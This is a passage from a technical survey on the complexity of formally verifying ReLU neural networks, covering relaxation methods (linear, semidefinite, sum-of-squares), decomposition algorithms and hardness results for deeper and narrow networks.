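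The layer has one input for each vertex except the last, whose value is fixed at 0, and one neuron max(0, x_i − x_j) for each arc from i to j. In the interior of a region, the inactive neurons correspond to the arcs that lead from a smaller value to a larger one, and such arcs cannot form a directed cycle. Conversely, for any set of arcs without a directed cycle, we can order the vertex values so that the corresponding neurons are inactive. The weight vectors of the active neurons have full rank exactly when their arcs connect all the vertices. The layer is therefore not injective exactly when the graph problem has a solution.

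In the graph with three vertices and arcs 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and 3 → 1, removing the first two arcs leaves only 3 → 1, which does not reach vertex 2. The corresponding layer has two inputs and three neurons, so it could not be injective in any case.

Each neuron in this construction has at most two inputs and no bias, so the problem remains hard even for sparse networks without biases. Froese and colleagues also proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm solves the problem in 2^{o(n+d)} time.

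### A search with at most d + 1 branches per step

The algorithm by Froese and colleagues (2024) searches for a region of low rank without listing all the regions. The search keeps a set A of neurons that it assumes to be active, which is empty at first, and considers only inputs where their weighted sums are at least zero. At each step it does the following:

1. If the weight vectors in A have rank d, it abandons this branch.
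2. It ignores every neuron whose weight vector is a linear combination of those in A, because activating such a neuron does not raise the rank.
3. It uses a linear program to look for an allowed input where all the remaining neurons are inactive. If there is one, the rank there is below d and the layer is not injective.
4. Otherwise, at least one remaining neuron has a nonnegative weighted sum at every allowed input. The search selects at most d + 1 neurons for which this is already true, and tries adding each of them to A in turn.

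The fourth step relies on Helly's theorem, which says that if finitely many convex sets in ℝ^d have no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common. Here each convex set consists of the allowed inputs where a given neuron's weighted sum is negative. No allowed input lies in all of these sets, so some d + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common. Linear programming duality finds the corresponding neurons in polynomial time.

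The search cannot miss a region of low rank. For any input inside such a region, at least one of the selected neurons is active each time the search branches, and the search explores that neuron's branch. Along these branches, the set A contains only neurons active at the input, so its rank stays below d until the third step succeeds.

Each added neuron raises the rank of A by one, because its weight vector is not a linear combination of the earlier ones. So no branch is longer than d steps, and the total running time is (d + 1)^d · poly(N).

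In the running example with its fourth neuron, the search begins with neurons 1 and 2, since x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be negative. When neuron 1 is active, the search can ignore neuron 2 and branches on neurons 3 and 4. Either choice gives rank 2 and ends the branch. The other half of the search is the same, so the search finishes after seven steps and the layer is injective. Without the fourth neuron, the linear program run right after the first branching finds an input such as (0, −1), where neuron 3 is inactive.

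If there are many inputs and few neurons, trying every activation pattern can be faster than this search. With 40 neurons and 20 inputs, (d + 1)^d is about 3 × 10^26, but there are only about 10^12 patterns.

### Why the search does not work for output bounds

The search is fast because it can skip any neuron whose weight vector is a combination of earlier ones. An output bound must still account for such a neuron because its output is part of the sum.

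The clique network illustrates the difference. All the spikes for one colour have parallel weight vectors, since they depend on the same input x_c. A search based on rank would choose one of their neurons as active and ignore the rest. But each vertex of that colour has a spike at a different position, and the output depends on which one x_c hits. After d choices, the rank would be full, but the search would still not have determined which vertices the input encodes. Because positivity is W[1]-hard with respect to d, no other search is likely to achieve a comparable running time.

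Computing the L2 Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in d even for convex networks, whose output weights are all nonnegative, so cancellation between positive and negative output weights only partly explains the hardness. The constant is the length of the longest sum of weight vectors, and any vector in the sum can change that length, even one that leaves the rank unchanged.

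## Neurons that share few inputs, and relaxations that are exact

The equality and convexity tests are fast because they treat one hyperplane at a time. Output bounds are also easy to verify when the network splits into parts with separate inputs, because a verifier can maximise each part by itself.

### One input per neuron

Suppose that every hidden neuron reads a single input. The network is then a sum of functions of one variable,

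f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d),

where f_j collects the neurons that read x_j. On a box the inputs vary independently, so the maximum of f is c plus the maxima of the f_j. Sorting the breakpoints of each f_j finds these in about n log n steps, whatever the signs of the output weights.

For example, take

f(x) = max(0, x1) − 3·max(0, x1 − 1) + 2·max(0, x2 − 2) − max(0, x2)

on the square [0, 3]². The part that depends on x1 has the values 0, 1 and −3 at x1 = 0, 1 and 3. The other part has the values 0, −2 and −1 at x2 = 0, 2 and 3. The maximum is therefore 1 + 0 = 1, at (1, 0).

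Such a network with 100 inputs and one breakpoint inside each interval has 2^100 linear regions, but 300 evaluations of the functions f_j are enough to verify it.

The method fails if each neuron may read two inputs, because the maximum-cut network has this form and is hard to verify on a box. It also fails if the input set is a general polyhedron. Let

f(x) = Σ |x_i − 1/2|

for v inputs, and let P be a polyhedron inside the unit box. Then f reaches v/2 on P exactly when P contains a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. To express a 3-SAT formula, let P consist of the points of the box where the three literals of every clause add up to at least 1. If the formula is satisfiable, the maximum is v/2. If it is not, and each clause contains three different variables, f is at most v/2 − 1, by the same rounding argument as for the 3-SAT network of Sälzer and Lange.

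A single equation is enough to make the problem hard. If P is the part of the box where 3x1 + 5x2 + 6x3 = 9, the point (1, 0, 1) gives f = 3/2. If the right-hand side is 10 instead, no subset of 3, 5 and 6 has that sum, and the maximum falls to 4/3. In general, deciding whether some subset has the required sum is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete when the numbers have many digits.

When the input region can be any polyhedron, limiting each neuron to one input loses no generality. Any two-layer network can be rewritten this way by adding an input z_i for each neuron, including the equations z_i = w_i·x + b_i in the constraints, and making z_i the only input to neuron i.

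### Groups without common inputs

The same idea works for groups of neurons, where the groups are the connected components of the graph that joins any two neurons sharing an input. If no constraint in P links the inputs of different groups, the maximum of f is again the sum of the groups' maxima. A group of s neurons needs at most 2^s linear programs, so exact verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the largest group. For example, 1,000 neurons in groups of ten need at most 102,400 small linear programs.

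A verifier should first remove the stable neurons, because they only add an affine function and so do not link any inputs. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, give an example with four inputs on the box [−1, 1]⁴:

f(x) = max(0, x1/2 + x2) + 2·max(0, x3 − x1/2) − max(0, x4) + max(0, x2 + 2).

The last neuron is always active and contributes x2 + 2. Of the other three, the first two share x1 and the third is alone. The third contributes at most 0. For the pair, together with the term x2, there are four cases, one for each set S of neurons treated as active:

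| S | Function | Maximum on the box |
|---|---|---|
| neither neuron | x2 | 1 |
| neuron 1 | x1/2 + 2·x2 | 2.5 |
| neuron 2 | −x1 + x2 + 2·x3 | 4 |
| both neurons | −x1/2 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 | 4.5 |

The maximum of f is therefore 2 + 4.5 + 0 = 6.5, for instance at (−1, 1, 1, −1).

Limiting how many neighbours each neuron has is not enough, because the neurons may still form one long chain. Subset sum can be written as such a chain. Let a_1, …, a_m be positive integers and B the required sum. The inputs s_1, …, s_(m−1) are running totals between 0 and the sum of all the a_i, with s_0 = 0 and s_m = B fixed. Write t_i = s_i − s_(i−1) for the i-th step, which should be either 0 or a_i. The negative of its distance from the nearer of these two values is

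t_i − 2·max(0, t_i) + 2·max(0, t_i − a_i/2) − 2·max(0, t_i − a_i).

Adding this up over all steps gives a two-layer network, in which the terms t_i add up to the constant B. Its maximum is 0 if some of the integers add up to B. Otherwise every choice of steps misses B by at least 1, and the maximum is at most −1. So verification on the box is coNP-hard even when each neuron has at most two inputs and shares them with at most eight other neurons. The hardness depends on integers with many digits, since a table of possible running totals solves subset sum quickly when the integers are small.

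### Relaxing one neuron at a time

When the groups are large, a verifier can replace the exact problem with a convex relaxation. The triangle relaxation described earlier uses three inequalities for each undecided neuron y = max(0, z) and gives one linear program of polynomial size.

On the maximum-cut network of a triangle,

f(x) = |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x1 − x3| on [0, 1]³,

the relaxation gives 3, while the true maximum is 2. Every weighted sum ranges over [−1, 1], so at the centre of the cube, where all of them are zero, the relaxation still allows each of the six neurons to output 1/2. For any graph, the triangle relaxation returns the total number of edges.

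The triangle is the best possible relaxation that uses only the weighted sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) obtains a tighter one by using the neuron's inputs directly. For a single neuron over a box, it describes the convex hull of all points (x, y), the smallest convex set that contains them. For max(0, x1 − x2) on the unit square, the hull has the upper bounds y ≤ x1 and y ≤ 1 − x2. The triangle has only their average, y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, which allows an output of 1/2 at the origin.

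The difference matters for the function x2 + max(0, x1 − x2), which is the larger of x1 and x2. On the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. The hull gives the true maximum of 1, since y ≤ 1 − x2 means x2 + y ≤ 1.

A hull may need exponentially many inequalities, up to 2.3 billion for a neuron with 30 inputs, but a verifier doesn't have to list them all. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give an algorithm that finds an inequality violated by a given point, if one exists, in time proportional to the number of inputs. The ellipsoid method can use this algorithm to solve the whole relaxation in polynomial time. Their faster approximate version verified more instances than any method limited to the triangle relaxation could.

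On the triangle graph, however, the one-neuron hulls still give a bound of 3. At the centre of the cube, they also allow each neuron to output 1/2, and the error arises because the neurons cannot all output 1/2 on the same input.

### Relaxing several neurons together

To capture such dependencies, a multi-neuron relaxation uses the convex hull of the points (x, y_1, …, y_k) for k neurons. On the triangle graph, the hulls of all pairs of neurons leave the bound at 3, but hulls of three neurons can lower it. The sum of the neurons max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x3) and max(0, x3 − x1) is the difference between the largest and smallest inputs, so every point in their hull satisfies y_1 + y_2 + y_3 ≤ 1. The same holds for the other three neurons, and the bound falls to 2.

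If the hull covers all the hidden neurons of a two-layer network, the bound is always exact. The output is an affine function of the hidden neurons' outputs, and an affine function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, attribute this result to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Mueller and colleagues, 2023).

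The standard linear program for such a hull can be very large, because it uses a separate copy of the variables for each region that the k hyperplanes make, so up to 2^k copies. Writing it for all n neurons together is as much work as listing the regions.

With more than one hidden layer, even unlimited hulls can fail to give exact bounds. Mao and colleagues consider the strongest relaxation that treats each layer separately. For every bounded input polytope and every error T, they construct a network on which its bound is wrong by at least T. This happens because the relaxation passes the convex hull of one layer's outputs to the next layer. If the rest of the network is not affine, it may take its largest value at a point of the hull that no input produces. The same problem remains when each hull covers several layers, as long as it covers at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the network's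 layers.

They also prove that two changes make the layer-by-layer relaxation complete, though a two-layer network needs neither. The first adds neurons that copy the input through every layer without changing the network's function. The second divides the input set into polytopes whose images remain convex polytopes in every layer.

Mao and colleagues also state that branch and bound with one-neuron relaxations must split the problem into at least as many parts as the network has activation patterns, while multi-neuron relaxations need at most that many. The lower bound can only be a worst-case one, because the triangle relaxation gives the exact range of max(0, x) on [−1, 1], from 0 to 1, without splitting, even though this network has two patterns.

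### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations capture some of the dependencies between all neurons without exponential size. They start from a description of the ReLU by quadratic constraints: y = max(0, z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The vector v contains the number 1, all inputs and all hidden outputs. The matrix M = vvᵀ contains every product of two entries of v, so each quadratic constraint on v is a linear constraint on M. The matrix has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning that aᵀMa ≥ 0 for every vector a. The relaxation keeps the linear constraints and semidefiniteness but drops the rank condition. The result is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that numerical methods can solve approximately. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced this relaxation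 for arbitrary ReLU networks and gave useful guarantees for three networks trained without regard to the relaxation.

Every positive semidefinite matrix whose top-left entry is 1 is the average of vvᵀ for some random vector v whose first entry is 1. The SDP therefore maximises the average output over random inputs and hidden outputs. The relaxation loses the requirement that every draw satisfy the constraints, which now have to hold only on average.

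For the triangle graph, the box constraints, written as x_i² ≤ x_i, imply that the averages of the three squared differences (x_i − x_j)² sum to at most 9/4. If each average is 3/4, the relaxation allows each |x_i − x_j| to be √(3/4), or about 0.87. The SDP bound is three times this, about 2.60, which is between the true maximum of 2 and the triangle relaxation's bound of 3.

This SDP can overestimate the maximum even for a single neuron. Let x lie in [−1, 1], with the constraint x² ≤ 1, and take the network max(0, 1.5x − 1), whose maximum is 0.5. Suppose x is 1 with probability 7/8 and −1 with probability 1/8, and y = 0.75x. All the constraints hold on average, but the average of y is 0.5625, which is above the true maximum. If the weighted sum of one neuron ranges from l < 0 to u > 0 on an interval and the output weight is positive, a short calculation shows that the SDP is exact if and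 only if |l| ≤ 3u. Here l = −2.5 and u = 0.5, so the condition fails. Adding the upper inequality of the triangle relaxation removes the error.

Theorems about exactness therefore need assumptions. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) gave an early condition for networks with one hidden layer. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) treats three cases:

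- a network with a single neuron, under a further condition,
- an ellipsoid as the input set,
- a box as the input set and a diagonal weight matrix, so that each neuron reads one input of its own.

The third case splits into separate one-neuron problems, and evaluating each neuron at its breakpoint and the ends of its interval already solves these.

The second case seems too general, since it places no limit on the number of neurons or their weights. Let a_1, a_2 and a_3 be unit vectors in the plane at angles of 120° to each other, and let f(x) = Σ |a_i·x| on the unit disc, which is a network with six neurons. Its true maximum is 2. For a random point on the unit circle, each (a_i·x)² is 1/2 on average, so the SDP allows each term to be 1/√2, and its bound is at least 3/√2, or about 2.12. The random vector that gives this value also satisfies, on average, every product of two of the inequalities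 y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, so adding these products to the SDP would not make it exact. In their 2026 paper, Azuma and colleagues use the ellipsoid case only for a single neuron.

### Sums of squares and pairs of neurons

The dual view of these programs is a search for algebraic proofs. To prove f ≤ t, one writes t − f as a sum of terms that are clearly nonnegative for every allowed input: squares of polynomials, and squares multiplied by expressions that the constraints make nonnegative. One may also add any multiple of an expression that the constraints make zero. For y = max(0, z) with z in [−1, 1], the bound y ≤ 1 follows from the identity

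1 − y = ½ [(1 − y)² + (y − z)² + (1 − z²)] − y(y − z).

The last term is zero for a ReLU, and the terms in the bracket are nonnegative. Anyone can check the proof by expanding it.

A relaxation of order ω allows terms of degree up to 2ω, and an SDP finds the best bound t that has such a proof. For a bounded input set, the bounds approach the true maximum as ω grows, but the SDPs quickly become larger. With ten inputs and 100 neurons, the main matrix has 111 rows at order 1, 6,216 at order 2 and 234,136 at order 3. Sparse versions are smaller because they use only polynomials in small blocks of variables.

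Azuma and colleagues prove that a sparse relaxation of order 2 is exact for certain networks on a box. Their condition uses the input-sharing graph, which has one vertex for each undecided neuron and an edge between two neurons that read a common input. The theorem assumes the following:

- The graph is a matching, i.e. each neuron shares inputs with at most one other.
- Each neuron without a partner satisfies one of the one-neuron conditions from the 2025 paper.
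- In each pair, the two neurons' weights on the shared inputs are parallel, so that the shared inputs matter only through a single number.
- Whatever the values of the shared inputs, each neuron of a pair can still be both active and inactive, depending on its private inputs.
- Within a pair, any linear terms that the stable neurons add to the output depend on the inputs only through the same combinations as the two neurons.

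The fourth assumption means that each neuron in a pair needs a private input. It excludes the two neurons that compute |x1 − x2|, although they form a matching by themselves.

The decomposition above already verifies all of these networks in polynomial time. In a matching, every group has at most two neurons, so the decomposition needs at most four linear programs per group, and it doesn't rely on the last three assumptions. Azuma and colleagues prove the decomposition as a step towards their theorem. The theorem is about the strength of the relaxation and doesn't add to the networks that a polynomial-time algorithm can verify.

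Their proof also shows that squares are not essential here. Under the stated assumptions, the hull of a pair is the intersection of the two one-neuron hulls, so the linear relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues is exact too. In the example with four inputs, interval arithmetic gives 7.5 and the triangle relaxation gives 7. The one-neuron hulls contain the inequalities

y_1 ≤ 3/4 + x1/2 + x2/4 and y_2 ≤ 3/4 − x1/2 + x3/4,

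and hence x2 + y_1 + 2·y_2 ≤ 9/4 − x1/2 + 5·x2/4 + x3/2 ≤ 4.5, which proves the true maximum of 6.5.

It is an open question whether the theorem extends from matchings to forests, which are graphs without cycles. The chain network for subset sum does not settle this, because the three neurons in each step share inputs with one another and so form a cycle.

### From an exact optimum to an exact verdict

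A relaxation whose optimum equals the true maximum may still be too hard to solve. The hull of all hidden neurons is one example. Another is completely positive programming, which *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* uses as a common framework for semidefinite methods. It requires M to be a sum of matrices vvᵀ, where each vector v has no negative entries. These programs can represent many quadratic problems exactly with only polynomially many variables, but optimising over such matrices is NP-hard in general.

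Sum-of-squares relaxations of a fixed order have polynomial size, so they cannot be exact for all two-layer networks unless P = NP. The size of a maximum cut is a whole number, so an estimate with an error below 1/2 would determine it. Relaxations of polynomial size can also be slow in practice. According to *SDP-CROWN*, which adds some of the strength of semidefinite methods to faster bounds, semidefinite methods are too slow for large networks.

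Even when a relaxation is exact and of moderate size, solving it may not settle whether f ≤ t. A linear program with rational data has a rational optimum that can be computed exactly. The optimum of an SDP may be irrational, like the bound 3√3/2 for the triangle graph, and solvers return approximations. For their example, Azuma and colleagues found an order-2 proof numerically, with an error of at most 1.49 × 10^−8 in each coefficient. The proof has at most 126 coefficients and its variables are at most 1.5 in absolute value, so these errors change the bound by less than 0.00001. If the squares in the proof are exact, it establishes f ≤ 6.50001, but not f ≤ 6.5.

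In principle, more precision closes this gap. The true maximum of a two-layer network on a bounded polyhedron is a rational number whose encoding length is polynomial in N, so if it differs from t, the difference is at least 2^(−p(N)) for some polynomial p. When the relaxation is exact, an approximation with error below half this bound decides the question. Ordinary floating-point solvers do not reach such precision, and their usual methods also need a positive definite feasible matrix. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how the relaxations of deep networks can lose this property.

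## What changes with more layers

A network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden ReLU layers of at most n neurons each, followed by an affine output. Exact verification stays in coNP because the activation pattern of all hidden layers at a counterexample still defines a linear program. But the algorithms become slower, and several questions that are easy for two layers become hard. For the last three tests in the table, the W-class applies to detecting that the property fails.

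| Question | Two layers | ℓ ≥ 3 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output exceed a limit? | n^d · poly(N), W[1]-hard | n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N), W[ℓ−1]-hard |
| The same with one input | n log n steps | polynomial for fixed ℓ, NP-hard if ℓ grows |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | n^d · poly(N), W[1]-hard | n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N), W[ℓ−1]-hard |
| Lipschitz constant within a factor | FPT in d for convex networks | NP-hard and W[ℓ−2]-hard for any factor |
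| Lower bound on a convex network | one linear program | one linear program |
| Is the function zero? | polynomial | coNP-hard, W[ℓ−2]-hard |
| Is the function convex? | polynomial | coNP-hard, W[ℓ−2]-hard |
| Is the map injective? | (d + 1)^d · poly(N) for the ReLU layer | coNP-hard, W[ℓ−2]-hard |

### Hyperplanes that bend

In the first hidden layer, each neuron switches along a whole hyperplane. In the second, a neuron's weighted sum depends on which first-layer neurons are active, so the place where it switches can bend. Take

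f(x) = max(0, 1 − |x1| − |x2|).

The first hidden layer has four neurons, which compute |x1| and |x2|, and the second has one. Where x1 and x2 are both positive, the second-layer neuron switches between active and inactive along the line x1 + x2 = 1. Where x1 is negative and x2 is positive, the line is −x1 + x2 = 1. The four pieces, one in each quadrant, form a diamond around the origin.

No two-layer network computes f on the whole plane. The kinks of a two-layer network run along entire lines, but f is zero everywhere outside the diamond and so has no kinks there.

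A verifier can still list the regions one layer at a time, using a method described by Froese and colleagues (2026). It first finds the regions of the first hidden layer and stores the affine formula for the layer's outputs on each. Within one region, the weighted sums of the next layer are affine functions of the input, so they define a hyperplane arrangement, and the verifier splits the region along those hyperplanes. It repeats this for every region and every further layer.

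Each layer multiplies the number of regions by at most O(n^d), so the final number is O(n^((ℓ−1)d)). Verification then solves one linear program for each combination of region and output constraint, which takes n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N) time in total.

With two inputs and 100 neurons per hidden layer, the bound rises from 5,051 regions for one hidden layer to about 25.5 million for two and 1.3 × 10^11 for three. At a millisecond per region, verification would take up to about 7 hours with two hidden layers and 4 years with three. A single hidden layer of 200 neurons would have at most 20,101 regions.

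Trained networks can have far fewer affine pieces than these bounds allow. For six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, the bound in the plane is about 4 × 10^18, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found fewer than 39,000 pieces on each slice of their collision avoidance network.

### Layers as logical gates

Froese and colleagues (2026) prove that for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, positivity is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to d, so each additional layer moves the problem up one level of the W-hierarchy. The proof is simpler for three or more layers than for two because a deeper network can evaluate logical formulas directly.

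For three layers, the proof starts from a W[2]-hard problem. Given a list of clauses without negations, can we satisfy all of them by setting only k variables to true? The network has k inputs, and x_c = i means that the c-th chosen variable is number i. The layers work as follows:

- The first hidden layer computes a spike of height 1 at x_c = i for every input c and variable i, as in the clique network.
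- The second hidden layer computes an OR for each clause. It adds up the spikes of the clause's variables to a sum S and computes max(0, S) − max(0, S − 1), which caps S at 1.
- The output computes an AND. For m clauses, it adds up the m capped values and subtracts m − 1.

Since no capped value exceeds 1, the output is positive only if all of them are positive. Every clause then contains a chosen variable.

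Suppose the clauses are (1 or 2), (2 or 3) and (3 or 4), and k = 2. The input (2, 3) gives the capped values 1, 1 and 1, so the output is 3 − 2 = 1. The input (2, 2) selects variable 2 twice and misses the third clause, so its sums are 2, 2 and 0. Without the cap, the output would be 4 − 2 = 2, which would wrongly indicate a solution. The second hidden layer is there to apply the cap, which lowers the output to 2 − 2 = 0.

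Each additional alternating level of AND and OR in a formula requires one more hidden layer. The network computes an AND of m values as max(0, S − m + 1) − max(0, S − m), where S is their sum. Deciding whether setting k variables to true can satisfy a formula with ℓ − 1 such levels is W[ℓ−1]-hard, so verifying networks with ℓ layers is also W[ℓ−1]-hard.

When ℓ − 1 is odd and at least 3, the innermost level consists of ANDs of negated variables. Choosing the same variable twice could then help satisfy these ANDs, because it sets fewer variables to true. To discourage this, the network adds min(1, |x_c − x_e|) for each pair of inputs, which reaches 1 only if the two inputs are at least 1 apart.

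It isn't known whether positivity for ℓ layers is harder than W[ℓ−1]. In the proof that two-layer positivity lies in W[P], a corner is identified by a list of d neurons. In a deeper network, the same neuron can have a different hyperplane in each region defined by the earlier layers, so the list is no longer enough to identify a point.

### One input is enough if the depth grows

For a two-layer network with one input, sorting the n breakpoints solves verification in about n log n steps. A one-input network with any fixed number of layers ℓ can still be verified in polynomial time, because it is linear on each of O(n^(ℓ−1)) intervals. But if the number of layers can grow with the instance, positivity is NP-hard even with one input.

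The proof packs the k choices into a single number as digits. With ten variables and k = 3, the input 472 stands for the variables 4, 7 and 2 (numbered from 0). The first hidden layer finds the leading digit with the step functions

max(0, 2(x − t + 1/2)) − max(0, 2(x − t)) for t = 100, 200, …, 900.

Each step is 0 up to t − 1/2 and 1 from t onwards. At x = 472, four of the steps are 1, so their sum is 4. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, and the next layer finds the 7 the same way, with steps at 10, 20, …, 90. After k hidden layers, the network has all the digits and passes them to the logical gates described above.

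If x is not a whole number, the computed digits may be fractions. The construction still works, because when the formula has no solution, the gates output at most zero for every real input.

Froese and colleagues (2026) also prove that, for networks with one input, it is NP-hard to decide whether the network computes a nonzero function, or to approximate its maximum or Lipschitz constant within any factor. Surjectivity is an exception, because a one-input network reaches every real number exactly when its outputs at 1 and −1 have opposite signs with all biases set to zero, which takes two evaluations to check. With two inputs and unbounded depth, surjectivity is NP-hard too.

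The digit construction also shows why the exponent contains the product of depth and dimension. For example, dividing k = 100 choices among ten inputs with ten digits each makes both d and the number of layers close to √k. An algorithm whose exponent grew only like ℓ + d would solve the problem of choosing k variables with an exponent of about √k instead of k. Froese and colleagues show that this is impossible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The NP-hardness and W-hardness results do not depend on that hypothesis.

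### What becomes hard at three layers

With two layers, one can test whether a function is zero or convex by adding up the bends on each hyperplane. One more hidden neuron is enough to defeat this test. Let g be the two-layer clique network with its output shifted, so that its maximum is 1 if the graph has the clique and at most 0 otherwise. Apply a ReLU to the output:

F(x) = max(0, g(x)).

F is a three-layer network, and it is zero everywhere exactly when there is no clique. Several hardness results follow from this single construction:

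- Deciding whether a three-layer network is zero is coNP-hard. Testing whether two three-layer networks are equal is therefore coNP-hard as well, because one of them may be the zero network.
- F always lies between 0 and 1. A bounded function on the whole space is convex only if it is constant, so F is convex exactly when there is no clique.
- The Lipschitz constant of F is zero if there is no clique and positive otherwise. An approximation within any factor would reveal which.
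- F is zero outside a large box. If it is not zero everywhere, no two-layer network computes it, for the same reason as with the diamond. Deciding whether a three-layer network has an equivalent two-layer network is therefore hard too.

In each case, Froese and colleagues (2026) prove that detecting the clique case is W[1]-hard with respect to d. The Lipschitz argument would not work for two layers, because the hyperplane test decides in polynomial time whether a two-layer network is constant.

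For injectivity, the search with (d + 1)^d branches applies only to a single ReLU layer. From three layers on, no fixed-parameter algorithm in d exists unless W[1] = FPT. To prove this, Froese and colleagues take a two-layer network f and add an input t. The new network outputs x unchanged, together with

h(x, t) = t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x)).

If f(x) ≤ 0, then h increases everywhere in t, with slopes 1, 3 and 1, so different inputs give different outputs. If f(x) > 0, then h rises, falls between t = 0 and t = f(x), and rises again. For example, if f(x) = 2, both t = −2 and t = 2 give h = −2. The three-layer network is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive.

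### Four neurons per layer

The constructions above still need wide layers. A two-layer network with at most four hidden neurons is trivial to verify, because it has at most 16 activation patterns. Depth removes this protection. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, study networks with one input, one output and a fixed number of neurons per hidden layer, called the width. For width 4, they prove two results:

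- Deciding whether the output is 0 for some x in [0, 1] is NP-complete.
- Deciding whether the output is at least 1/2 for every x in [0, 1] is coNP-complete.

The base-4 digits of x encode the truth values of v variables, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The network processes one digit at a time, so it needs many layers but few neurons in each. The difficulty is that a verifier has to consider every real number in [0, 1], and most of them are not encodings.

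To detect such inputs, the network approximates this function:

F(x) = 4x − 1 on [1/4, 1/2), 4x − 3 on [3/4, 1], and 1 elsewhere.

F removes the first base-4 digit of its input if that digit is 1 or 3, and otherwise returns 1. It maps 1 to itself. For example, 7/16 has the digits 1 and 3, so applying F once gives 3/4 and applying it again gives 0. The first digit of 1/2 is 2, so F maps it to 1. After v applications, the result is 0 exactly when the input is one of the 2^v encodings.

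F jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4, and a ReLU network cannot reproduce these jumps. The network replaces each one with a steep descent over an interval of length ε. This creates false zeros, but only very close to numbers that encode fewer than v digits. Another part of the network fills in the missing digits, and ε is small enough that the remaining error cannot make an unsatisfied clause appear satisfied. In each layer, one of the four neurons carries the result of F to the output.

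The descent has slope 1/ε, where ε is 4^−(m² + m + 2mv + 2v + 2) for m clauses and v variables. With ten variables and 40 clauses, the slope is 2^4924. Writing this number down takes only polynomially many bits, so the theorem holds, but it is far above the double-precision limit of about 2^1024.

When inputs are restricted to the set of encodings, width 3 is enough for NP-completeness. Width 1 is easy because the network computes a monotone function with at most 2L + 2 affine pieces, where L is the number of hidden layers. Widths 2 and 3 on [0, 1] and width 2 on the encodings remain open.

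### Applying the same network repeatedly

A network that controls a machine runs again and again, so safety can depend on what happens after many steps. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, consider a ReLU network of width 4 that maps [0, 1]⁴ to itself. Given a set of starting points and a target set, both described by linear inequalities, they ask whether some starting point reaches the target within T applications. The answer depends on how the input specifies T:

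- If T is written in unary, as a string of T symbols, the problem is NP-complete.
- If T is written in binary, it is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the analogue of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time.
- If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm solves it in all cases.

These results hold even if both sets are boxes. Unlike NP-completeness, NEXP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption.

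The proof simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. One coordinate stores the tape to the left of the machine's position, and another stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape, again as base-4 digits. A third is working space. The fourth starts at 0, becomes positive as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit, and never decreases. The target set requires this coordinate to be 0, so invalid starting points cannot produce a false "yes".

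When the network is applied once, the problem is NP-complete for width 4. Applying a network T times is the same as running a network T times as deep, and if T is written in binary, that depth can be exponential in the number of digits. The harder complexity classes therefore come from this compact description and do not apply to a network whose layers are all written out.

### Deep networks that stay easy

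Depth alone does not make verification slow in low dimension. Ferlez and Shoukry analyse two-level lattice networks, which compute

f(x) = max over j of min over i in s_j of g_i(x),

where g_1, …, g_r are affine functions and s_1, …, s_M are subsets of their indices. ReLU layers can compute maxima by pairwise comparisons, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), and minima in the same way. The network is therefore deep, but its structure is fixed.

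The order of the numbers g_i(x) determines which g_i equals f at x. This order can change only where two of the functions are equal, so it is constant within each region of the single arrangement formed by the r(r − 1)/2 hyperplanes g_i = g_j. Therefore, f equals one of the g_i on each region.

The diamond function from above has this form, since it is the larger of 0 and the minimum of the four functions 1 ± x1 ± x2. These five affine functions form ten pairs, but the lines where the two functions in a pair are equal include only eight different ones, which divide the plane into 24 regions. The diamond function has only five affine pieces, so a verifier that checks all 24 regions does more work than necessary, but none of the lines bend.

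For a lattice network with m outputs, p inequalities for P and k for Q, Ferlez and Shoukry prove a running time of

k · O(m^(d+2) · d · M · r^(2d+3) / d!) · LP(m·r² + p, d).

For fixed d, m and constraint sets, this is polynomial in r and M, and therefore in the size of the network, regardless of how many layers the comparisons take.

They tested the method on random networks with two inputs, one output and r = M between 8 and 64, with 20 networks of each size. Over this range, the number of lines rises from 28 to 2,016, and the largest possible number of regions rises from 407 to about 2 million. The time to list the regions grew almost in proportion to their number. In a second experiment, each network controlled a linear system, and the verifier checked whether a given set of states maps into itself. The set never did, so the verifier nearly always stopped early at a counterexample, and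 the experiment gives little information about how long a complete proof takes.

Finding an upper bound on one output does not require listing regions. Each of the M inner minima is a concave function, so one linear program finds its maximum over P. The largest of these maxima is the maximum of f over P, so M linear programs are enough in any dimension. For the largest networks in the experiments, this takes 64 programs instead of up to 2 million.

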